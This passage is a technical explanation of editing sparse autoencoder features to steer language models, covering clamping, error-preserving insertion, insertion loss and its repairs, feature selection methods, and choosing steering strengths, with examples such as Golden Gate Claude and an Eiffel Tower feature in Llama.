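Clamping fixes feature $i$ at a value $c$, regardless of the value the encoder computed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as writing $c$ into entry $i$ of the code and decoding the result. Researchers often express $c$ as a multiple of the feature's maximum, the largest value it took on a sample of text.

Scaling multiplies $z_i$ by a number $s$. This strengthens or weakens the feature where it is already active and has no effect where $z_i$ is zero.

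Setting a feature to zero, which researchers often call ablation, removes its contribution to the reconstruction. Clamping the feature to 0 or scaling it by 0 gives the same result.

Adding a decoder direction bypasses the code and changes the activation itself:

$$x' = x + \alpha w_i$$

*Qwen-Scope* describes this as a common form of feature steering, with a positive $\alpha$ to amplify the feature and a negative one to suppress it. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also uses addition in its main experiments, and notes that most of Anthropic's work uses clamping instead. An edit can also involve several features. He et al. add 15 decoder directions at once by default, each with its own strength, because they think a single feature is too narrow to represent an instruction such as "translate this into French".

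The steering test in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a hybrid method. It adds $\alpha (x \cdot w_i)\, w_i$ to the activation $x$, where $w_i$ is the feature's direction and has length one. As in scaling, the amount added is proportional to how far the activation already extends along that direction. But the test measures this with a dot product instead of the feature's value in the code, so it can change the activation even where the encoder has left the feature at zero.

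### What an edit does to the activation

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error before any edit. The decoder is linear, so changing feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $c$ moves the reconstruction by $(c - z_i)\,w_i$ and by nothing else. If the program adds $e$ back after decoding, layer 13 receives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - z_i)\,w_i + e = x + (c - z_i)\,w_i$$

The activation has then changed by exactly $(c - z_i)$ times the feature's decoder direction. If the program leaves $e$ out, layer 13 receives

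$$x' = x - e + (c - z_i)\,w_i$$

and the change also includes $-e$, which has nothing to do with the edit. These can be called error-preserving insertion and replacing insertion. The clamping formula in *AxBench* adds the error back. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* treats the error as an optional correction.

With the error preserved, the four edits differ only in how far they move the activation along $w_i$:

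| Edit | Change to the activation | Change where the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to $c$ | $(c - z_i)\,w_i$ | $c\,w_i$ |
| Scale by $s$ | $(s - 1)\,z_i\,w_i$ | None |
| Set to zero | $-z_i\,w_i$ | None |
| Add the direction | $\alpha\,w_i$ | $\alpha\,w_i$ |

Clamping an inactive feature to $c$ is the same as adding its decoder direction with $\alpha = c$. The two edits differ only on tokens where the feature is already active, because clamping then adds less.

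The two-dimensional activation from the ReLU example, (3, 0.2), shows what the error contributes. Here the SAE is a top-K SAE with K = 1, no offset, and the same three directions for encoding and decoding: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder computes 3, 0.2 and −1.96 and keeps only the 3, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 0.2).

| Edit | Activation with the error preserved | Activation with the error dropped |
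|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0) |
| Clamp feature 1 to 5 | (5, 0.2) | (5, 0) |
| Set feature 1 to zero | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Clamp feature 2 to 2 | (3, 2.2) | (3, 2) |

In the bottom row, the user asked for 2 units of feature 2 and got 2.2, because the error already contained 0.2 along that direction, which the top-K step had discarded. Clamping a feature while preserving the error sets its value in the code, but the amount of the concept in the activation can differ from that value.

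This matters more when the aim is to remove a concept. The ReLU SAE from the earlier example gave feature 1 a value of 2.5 instead of 3, because of its bias. Setting that feature to zero and adding the error back leaves (0.5, 0.2), so a sixth of the concept is still there. Dropping the error gives (0, 0), which removes the concept completely but also removes everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct, some of which can be important to the model's performance. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that traced the effects of SAE features on a model's performance and found that a significant part of the effect ran through the reconstruction error.

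The identity also shows that a user needs little of the SAE while the model is running. Adding a fixed amount of one direction takes 2,304 additions per token on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 38 million multiplications for running the encoder of an SAE with 16,384 features. If the amount is the same on every token, an engineer can build the vector into the model as a constant offset at layer 12. Clamping also requires the current value $z_i$, which can be computed from one row of the encoder in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE but requires the whole encoder in a top-K SAE.

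The identity covers a single activation at a single layer, and doesn't predict what later layers will do with it. Encoding the edited activation again can also change the values of other features. The encoder's output for feature $j$ shifts by $(c - z_i)$ times the dot product of its encoder row with $w_i$. In the toy example, clamping feature 1 to −5 with the error preserved gives (−5, 0.2). Encoding that vector gives −5, 0.2 and 2.84, so feature 3, which points roughly the opposite way, is now the active one. Pushing a feature far below zero may therefore introduce a different concept as well as remove the intended one.

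### Edits before and after the top-K selection

The identity assumes that the edit comes after the top-K step. Editing the encoder's outputs before selecting the K largest can give quite a different result.

In the toy SAE, the encoder outputs are 3, 0.2 and −1.96, and K is 1. Suppose the user wants to set feature 2 to 2. If the program makes this edit before the selection, the selection keeps feature 1, whose value is 3, and discards the edit. If the user tries 5 instead, the selection keeps feature 2 and sets feature 1 to zero, even though the user didn't edit feature 1. The code becomes (0, 5, 0), and with the error added back the activation is (0, 5.2). Setting feature 2 to 5 after the selection preserves feature 1, giving the code (3, 5, 0) and the activation (3, 5.2).

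In general, if an edit before the selection brings in feature $i$ at value $c$ and pushes out feature $j$, the change to the activation is

$$c\,w_i - z_j\,w_j$$

The feature that drops out is the weakest of the K, so at K = 50 or 100 one such edit probably does little harm. Editing 15 features at once could push out 15 others.

Setting a feature to zero before the selection has the opposite effect, because it frees a place in the top K. In the toy SAE, feature 2 takes that place with its value of 0.2. If the program then adds back the error from the unedited reconstruction, which contains the same 0.2, feature 2 is counted twice and the activation becomes (0, 0.4). If the program drops the error, the activation becomes (0, 0.2), which is the original activation with only feature 1 removed. An early edit can therefore work well with replacing insertion, but it needs care with error-preserving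 insertion.

Editing a feature after the TopK selection can't push other features out. The code may then have K + 1 active features, which does no harm because the decoder sums whatever it receives. JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs after training, use fixed thresholds, so editing one feature doesn't push out others there either.

The problem can also occur when there are SAEs at two layers. An edit at layer 12 changes the activation that a top-K SAE at layer 20 encodes. Because this change comes before the second SAE selects its features, it can alter which features are active at layer 20 even if the user edits nothing there.

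### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of clamping comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues inserted their SAEs halfway through the model. One of the 34 million features in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, in several languages and in pictures. It also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions.

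A reissue of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that the model began to describe itself as the bridge when this feature was clamped to 10 times its maximum. Anthropic then put the modified model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

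In *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) wrote that Anthropic added a Golden Gate Bridge vector to the model's internal representation of every word. Golden Gate Claude was made by clamping the feature to ten times its maximum, but this is almost the same as adding one constant vector in the middle of the model. If the maximum is $m$, the clamp adds $10m$ times the decoder direction on tokens where the feature is inactive. On tokens where the feature is active but within its usual range, the clamp adds at least $9m$ times that direction.

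The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third could have been left unexplained. According to *AxBench*, the clamping in this work added the reconstruction error back, so the unexplained part still reached the later layers. Without this step, the model that users talked to would have lost a good deal of information in addition to having its bridge feature clamped.

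Anthropic distinguished the demonstration from fine-tuning and from a system prompt telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge, calling it "a precise, surgical change". The phrase fits the change to the activation, which ran along a single direction, but not the behaviour, since most answers mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant.

Other clamps in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had more specific effects. One feature is active on many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variable names to division by zero. Clamping it to 3 times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the code contained a misspelled variable, clamping the feature to −5 times its maximum made the model give the output the code would have produced without the mistake. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative value, but given one, the decoder subtracts the feature's direction. Another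 feature represents functions that add numbers. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum made the model say that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explain that the function computes a sum.

The researchers chose the features in these demonstrations because their meanings were clear, and they reported no success rate. The demonstrations still show that a feature's decoder direction can have the effect its activations suggest, even on text where the feature would normally be inactive. The next section covers how to find such features and how strongly to edit them.

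### The cost of insertion without an edit

With error-preserving insertion, an unedited SAE leaves the model's output unchanged, because $\hat{x} + e = x$. Replacing insertion makes the model's predictions worse even before any edit, and the resulting increase in loss is called the insertion loss.

The GPT-4 SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, which they inserted five-sixths of the way through the model, looks poor on their compute measure (10%) and nearly perfect on the older one (98.2%). The usual name for the older score is "loss recovered", and its standard formula is

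$$R = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is its loss with the SAE inserted, and $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is its loss when the whole activation is set to zero.

Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far for those tokens, so $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is extremely high and the denominator is large. If the original loss were 2 nats and the loss after zeroing were 10, a score of 98.2% would mean that the SAE raised the loss by 1.8% of the 8-nat difference, or 0.144 nats. The model would then typically give the correct next token about 13% less probability.

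The compute measure compares the same increase in loss with the reduction gained from more training compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a large model needs much more compute for a small improvement. In the invented example, the two scores would agree if the last tenfold increase in compute had lowered the loss by 0.144. The compute measure is the better guide for someone who wants to use the model, because a model with a zeroed residual stream is not a realistic alternative.

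Average loss doesn't show which abilities suffer. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with and without an SAE's output replacing an activation. Gemma-2-2B fell from 49.3% to 44.2%, the 9B model from 70.0% to 64.2%, and the 27B model from 72.1% to 70.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the smallest model lost about a fifth of its margin above chance.

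Replacing activations at several layers is far worse than replacing them at one. With SAEs at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 3.55 nats. With five it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. With seven, at a different set of layers, it was 7.83. The errors from one SAE feed into the next, which was trained only on undamaged activations.

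### Repairing the damage

The ordinary training loss gives every part of the reconstruction error equal weight. But an error along a direction that later layers don't use has no effect on the output, while a small error along another direction may change the next word. The repairs therefore train on the model's predictions, usually by minimising the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities with the SAE are from those without it.

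Braun and colleagues trained SAEs this way from the start, which they call end-to-end training. They froze the language model, replaced its activation with the SAE's output, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's output probabilities without and with the SAE, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. On GPT-2 small, the insertion loss was less than 45% of that of a standard SAE with the same average number of active features. At about equal insertion loss, the standard SAE needed 69 active features per token and the end-to-end one needed 28. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Neither a larger standard SAE nor twice as much training data noticeably narrowed the gap.

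This loss has no term that makes the SAE reproduce the activation. The SAE can therefore reach the right predictions by sending unusual activations through the later layers, and activations at every later layer did differ much more from the originals than they did with a standard SAE. The features also varied with the random seed used in training. Braun's group therefore tried a second version that also penalises differences at later layers. It needed 37 active features for a slightly lower insertion loss, and its later activations were about as close to the originals as a standard SAE's. This version seems the safer choice for editing features, since an edit is only predictable if the rest of the model is working more or less normally.

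A much cheaper repair is to use the KL divergence only at the end of training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction alone until the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run. He then switched to

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

and reset $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms were equally large. This cut the insertion loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at K = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At K = 20 it did worse, and the fine-tuning hadn't converged.

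The remaining repair adapts the model and leaves the SAE unchanged. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* inserted a frozen SAE, added LoRA matrices to the attention and MLP blocks, and trained them on 15 million tokens to match the original model's predictions. This removed 30–55% of the insertion loss and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Training an adapter on only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all the later layers. Predictions improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens. With three SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, and with seven it fell from 7.83 to 2.78. On MMLU, Gemma-2-2B recovered only 1.6 of the 5.1 points it had lost.

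| Repair | What it trains | Reduction in insertion loss | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training (Braun and colleagues) | The SAE, from the start | More than 55% | 2–3.5 times as long as a standard SAE |
| Short fine-tune (Karvonen) | The SAE, at the end | 20–50% | The last 25 million tokens |
| Low-rank adaptation (*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*) | The model around the SAE | 30–55% | 15 million tokens |

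The percentages come from different models and SAEs, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Karvonen compared two of the methods directly, using one top-K SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than LoRA applied to all of the model's layers, and much better than LoRA applied to only the layers after the SAE. Fine-tuning the SAE also leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

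Karvonen found that adding a second repair to the first brought very little further improvement, and that a rank-2 LoRA on the SAE's own weights gave more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning the whole SAE. Both results suggest that standard training leaves one fairly simple error that any of these methods can correct, though none of them removes the remaining error.

A lower insertion loss doesn't necessarily make an SAE's features better for editing. Karvonen evaluated this with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. One of them, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as a city's country, without changing related facts, such as its language. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved substantially on RAVEL, but fine-tuned top-K SAEs got slightly worse. SAEs with full end-to-end training scored notably lower than standard ones on RAVEL and on two tests that remove features to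 see whether only the intended concept disappears. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may have learned different features that lead to similar predictions, and that SAEBench may give higher scores to features that are easy to interpret than to the ones the model uses.

The low-rank adapters slightly improved steering in a test on four features, including ones for San Francisco and Donald Trump. With them, steering raised the likelihood of matching text by 0.4 to 2.5 points more than it did without them, on a scale of 0 to 100, with almost no effect on unrelated text. Someone who only wants to strengthen a feature can avoid insertion loss altogether by adding the error back. The repairs are mainly useful when the later layers must receive only the SAE's output, for instance because the user wants to remove a concept without leaving part of it in the error.

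## Choosing which features to edit and how strongly

Someone who wants a particular change in behaviour has to find a suitable feature among tens or hundreds of thousands at each layer, and then choose a value for it. The obvious method, turning up a feature that is active on text about the desired concept, often fails. The feature may not make the model produce the concept at all, or the chosen value may be too low to have an effect or so high that the text becomes incoherent.

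### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which the encoder makes it most active. An edit uses only the decoder direction, and its effect depends on what later layers compute from that direction. A feature might be active on French text because later layers use it to parse the grammar, while a different direction determines which language the model writes in. Ordinary SAE training wouldn't distinguish these two roles, since it rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

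The layer matters too. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It cites an Anthropic analysis in which early-layer features generally respond to specific input tokens, while late-layer features are active when the model is about to output certain tokens. People who steer models therefore tend to choose middle layers, where they expect more abstract concepts.

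One cheap check on a feature's effect is to skip the remaining layers. The model converts its final residual stream into token scores with a matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. Ignoring the normalisation before this step, adding $\alpha w_i$ changes the scores directly by

$$\Delta \ell = \alpha\, W_U w_i$$

The largest entries show which tokens the feature promotes directly, but in a middle layer these can be a misleading guide to the feature's effect. Louapre's feature is in layer 15 of 32, and its strongest activations are clearly on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. But according to Neuronpedia (a website for browsing and testing published features), the tokens it promotes most include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", each by only 0.07. Adding enough of the feature's direction still makes the model talk about the tower, so most of that effect must come from how later layers process it.

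Individual neurons can also have effects that a description of their activity misses. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, give every feature separate scores for detection and effect. Let $A_i$ be the tokens on which feature $i$ is most active, and $P_i$ the tokens it promotes most in the direct calculation above. In simplified form, the scores are

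$$S_{\mathrm{in}}(i) = \frac{|A_i \cap P_i|}{|A_i|}$$

$$S_{\mathrm{out}}(i) = p(P_i \mid \text{feature } i \text{ amplified}) - p(P_i \mid \text{no edit})$$

The input score is high if a feature's direction mostly promotes the tokens that activate it. The output score measures how much more likely the promoted tokens become when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt, and its full version also accounts for their rank in the vocabulary. Features rarely scored high on both. Steering worked two to three times as well without the features that had low output scores.

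The filter takes little work to run because it needs no labelled examples or long generated texts. But $P_i$ comes from the direct calculation, so a feature like Louapre's, whose promoted tokens have nothing to do with the tower, could get a low output score and still be useful for steering.

### Contrasting positive and negative examples

*Qwen-Scope* divides the usual selection methods into automatic interpretation and contrastive methods. In automatic interpretation, a language model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a short description, and the user searches the descriptions. A contrastive method starts from the behaviour:

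1. Collect texts that clearly have the desired property, and others that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model and the SAE, and average each feature's value over each set.
3. Rank the features by the difference between the averages.
4. Steer with the features at the top.

The Qwen Team gives two examples of steering. In the first, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by their activation on that answer and found a highly active Chinese-language feature. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. In the second, activating a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style. These are single cases without a success rate, and language is probably an easy target, since the feature activates on the same kind of text that the user wants to add or remove.

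The negative examples decide what the difference means. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, wanted the features behind the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use when someone asks what fascinates them. Comparing those answers only with recipes and car instructions would also pick up features for any introspective question. They therefore used three sets of answers: introspective ones with the vocabulary (A), introspective ones without it (B) and practical instructions (C). The score for feature $i$ is

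$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[N(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B)_i + N(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_C)_i\right]$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the list of average feature values in a set, and $N$ rescales a list of differences to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across all features. A feature needs a large difference from both B and C to be sure of a high rank.

Even a well-chosen contrast measures only when features are active. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the highest-ranked features are the best ones to steer with. They ranked features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B by four different statistics and steered with the top 100 to 1,500. As they added features, success generally rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. On Gemma, they then combined the top 50 features with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the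 32 resulting sets worked better than the top 100.

They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features with similar directions. A feature that is active on only a few of the examples gets a low rank, even if its direction is as useful as a higher-ranked feature's. Their method therefore works down the ranking and, for each main feature it selects, adds its neighbours, which are the features with the most similar directions in a larger candidate pool. It stops when the set reaches its intended size. It then multiplies each neighbour's strength by its highest cosine similarity to any main feature, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 gets 60% of its usual strength.

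The table gives their success rates for making Llama-2-7B's output less toxic. Without steering, the rate was 62.8%.

| Features rank high if | Top-ranked features only | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Their average value differs most | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| They differ most in how often they are active | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| They differ in both respects | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Their values carry the most information about the behaviour | 76.6% | 77.8% |

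The top row has the largest gain in the study, 4.5 points, but the same ranking gained only 0.02 points on Gemma-2-2B. Fluency hardly changed in either case. Neighbours therefore help somewhat, though less than the choice of statistic does. Someone who adds up a hundred or more features is also no longer editing a single named concept.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looks only at how often a feature is active. If this happens with frequency $p$ in the target texts and $q$ in the comparison texts, the feature's score is

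$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The score runs from 0, for a feature that is equally common in both, to 1 bit, for one that always tells them apart. A feature active on 60% of target tokens and 10% of the others scores about 0.21.

Morise then uses the SAE to predict what an edit would do. The method decodes a proposed set of changes, encodes the resulting vector, and estimates how the frequencies of all the features would shift, including those the user didn't choose. It adds features one at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the predicted distance from the target, and excludes any that would move the model too far from general text. With a top-K SAE (K = 256) on Llama 3.1 8B, it steered the model towards seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. A judge model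 scored whether the model produced the intended kind, and the scores peaked above 0.9 out of 1 for four kinds and at about 0.6 for the worst. The method beat an existing contrastive method on six of the seven.

### Selecting by results

CorrSteer, a method by Cho and colleagues (2025), needs no pairs of contrasting texts. The model answers a set of questions, and the method records whether each answer was right ($y$ = 1) or wrong ($y$ = 0) and how active each feature was on the tokens the model generated. It then ranks the features by their correlation with success:

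$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_i, y)}{\sigma_{z_i}\,\sigma_y}$$

The steering strength for each selected feature is its average value on successful answers, so no separate search is needed. But a feature can correlate with correct answers without causing them. For example, a feature that is active on easy questions will correlate with correct answers, but turning it up won't make a hard question easier. Anyone using the method still needs to check the edit on new questions.

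SAE-TS, from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), measures effects directly. The researchers steer the model with many different vectors, generate text each time, and use an SAE to record how the features in that text differ from normal. They fit a linear map to the results,

$$\Delta f \approx M v + b$$

where $v$ is a steering vector and $\Delta f$ is the predicted change in every feature. To produce a concept, they choose a $v$ with a large predicted effect on that concept's feature and little effect on the others. Usually this isn't the feature's own decoder direction. The feature serves as a detector for the concept in the finished text, which is the job its label describes. The map is expensive to fit, but one map serves every target feature at that layer.

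### How well AI agents choose

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents search for features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each of the 20 tasks named a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and a layer whose SAE has 131,072 features. An agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which features were most active on them, or measure particular candidate features. It then submitted one feature.

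The benchmark scores how well a feature distinguishes texts about the concept from unrelated texts and from confusable ones, such as an English text about Portuguese. On this scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For steering, a judge model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expresses the concept, and the score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0, \frac{T_f - \max(T_{\mathrm{base}}, T_{\mathrm{random}})}{4}\right)$$

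where $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature added, $T_{\mathrm{base}}$ the rating without an edit, and $T_{\mathrm{random}}$ the rating with a random direction of the same length.

| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-chosen features | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |

The expert features raised the rating by an average of 2.3 points out of 4, and the best agent's features by about 1.3. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their measurements and had trouble separating a concept from the format of the text.

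The steering gap may not be entirely due to the agents' judgement. Their tool showed only activations, so they couldn't try steering with a feature before submitting it. Some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, which people had presumably chosen because they worked. The expert features also kept a preset strength, while the benchmark used five trial prompts to set the strength of the agents' features so as to limit degraded text. Still, the results show that choosing a feature by its activations, even carefully, often fails to find one that steers well.

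### Setting the strength

A raw steering strength means little outside the layer where it was measured. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used steering directions that all have length one, and chose their main range of strengths based on the average length, or norm, of the residual stream on their prompts.

| Model and layer | Average residual norm | Largest strength in the main range | Strength as a fraction of the norm |
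|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

A strength of 10 is therefore substantial in Llama and negligible in Qwen. The fraction $\rho = |\alpha| / \lVert x \rVert$ is easier to compare across models. If the added direction is at right angles to the activation, the activation's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}$, which is an increase of only 12% at $\rho$ = 0.5. At $\rho$ = 3, the added vector is three times as long as the original activation. Later layers rescale their input before using it, so the original content then reaches them at about a third of its usual size.

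The average norm depends on which tokens are included. On Qwen, it was 1,577 over the prompts but about 840 over the generated text, so the same constant is almost twice as strong relative to the activation during generation. On Llama 3.1 8B, Louapre found norms roughly equal to the layer number, which would give about 19 at layer 19 instead of 35. Chat-format markers probably explain some of the difference, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen included them and Louapre used a passage from *Moby-Dick*.

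The other common unit of strength is the feature's maximum value. This was 4.77 for Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature. He added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 14 and generated answers to 50 prompts at each setting. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

| Strength | What happened |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Answers were almost the same as without steering |
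| 5 to 10 | The tower began to appear, while fluency and instruction-following fell |
| Above 10 | Mentions of the tower declined and the text turned into repetition, such as "E E E E" |

Louapre's best setting for the tower feature was 8.5, about half the residual norm and just under twice the feature's maximum. Anthropic clamped its bridge feature to ten times its maximum. Ten times the tower feature's maximum would be nearly 48, almost three times the residual norm, and Louapre got gibberish almost every time he went above 20. He couldn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the bridge feature's maximum was much smaller relative to Claude's residual norm. Comparing multiples of the maximum would hide this, because they don't show how large a change is relative to the rest of the activation.

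The useful range of strengths also depended on the prompt. At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but gave business ideas with no obvious connection to the tower. At strength 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was repetitive nonsense, so a single fixed strength can't suit both prompts.

Louapre chose a steering strength of 8.5 using the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. Choosing by the ordinary average would have led to no steering at all, since an unsteered answer that scores 0, 2 and 2 averages 1.33. On 400 prompts, steering at 8.5 averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, but the average harmonic mean was only 0.44. Because the scores are whole numbers, an answer's harmonic mean is either 0 or at least 1, so at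 least 56% of the answers must have scored 0 on at least one of the three measures.

Clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding its direction increased mentions of the tower without hurting the other scores. *AxBench* had found the opposite on Gemma models. Louapre suggests that clamping may stop the feature from building up as the model reads its own sentences about the tower, or may counteract other features that suppress it, but he didn't test either explanation. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens improved fluency further.

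Finding the upper limit requires a good test for degraded text. Louapre counted repeated three-word sequences, and the count had a correlation of −0.9 with the judge's fluency scores. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for loops and short answers can miss degraded text. At some settings, these checks detected no degraded answers even though the variety of words had dropped to a third of its normal level.

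### When more strength changes the effect

Strengthening an edit can change the kind of behaviour it produces, although the usual expectation is more of the same concept until the text breaks down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an example in Qwen. The texts on which the feature is most active suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, the model had started to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at +1,000 none of its answers contained a disclaimer. On Gemma-2-2B, turning a similar feature down to −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

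Of the two features compared with the Qwen feature, one changed the output steadily in a single direction as its strength rose. The other seemed to switch as well, but only because its text had broken down. Real switches may be uncommon. The Gemma example was coherent and the Qwen one only partly so, and a planned search through 50 high-ranking Qwen features found no other coherent switches. The search couldn't settle how common they are, though, because the text was already degraded at the strengths that changed its style.

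A feature label tested at one strength may be wrong at another. A better test uses several strengths and compares the results with those from a random direction of the same length, since any large enough change to the model's activations will alter its output. Combinations of features need to be tested separately, because suppressing three Qwen features together damaged unrelated answers, such as recipes, that suppressing any one of them had left intact.

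### Whether features are stable units

All these methods require the SAE to have a feature for the concept. How an SAE divides up concepts depends partly on its size, its sparsity and chance.

Feature splitting affects what a single edit adds. Suppose a wide SAE has no feature for a concept with direction $v$, but has several for the concept in particular contexts, with directions $v + u_1$, $v + u_2$ and so on. Steering with the first adds the context $u_1$ along with the concept. Averaging $m$ of them gives

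$$v + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

and the contexts partly cancel if they are unrelated. This is a reason to expect neighbouring features to help. They won't help much if the features are nearly duplicates, and that may be what Louapre ran into. He found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers and steered with eight of them, using an automated search to set their strengths. Fluency and instruction-following improved, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the overall score was only marginally better than with one feature. He also points out that the search may have missed the best settings, because the scores were so noisy.

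Absorption mainly interferes with removing features. In the earlier example, a feature for words beginning with "s" is inactive on "snake" because the snake feature covers that word. If the general direction is $g$ and the part specific to snakes is $s$, the snake feature's decoder direction is roughly $g + s$, so setting the general feature to zero leaves $g$ in place on every "snake" token. Adding the general feature's direction still works because it doesn't depend on where the feature is active.

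The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialise their weights. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Top-K SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. A feature number therefore identifies a feature only within the exact SAE it came from, and someone who retrains an SAE may have to search for the feature again. An edit can still work even if another SAE would not have found the same feature, because its effect comes from the feature's direction.

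Training a larger SAE doesn't produce a final list of features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found that larger ones contained some information that smaller ones had missed, along with finer versions of the smaller ones' features. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The right level for editing depends on whether the model should mention Einstein, which needs the combined feature, or discuss scientists, which needs the "scientist" part.

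### Choosing neurons instead

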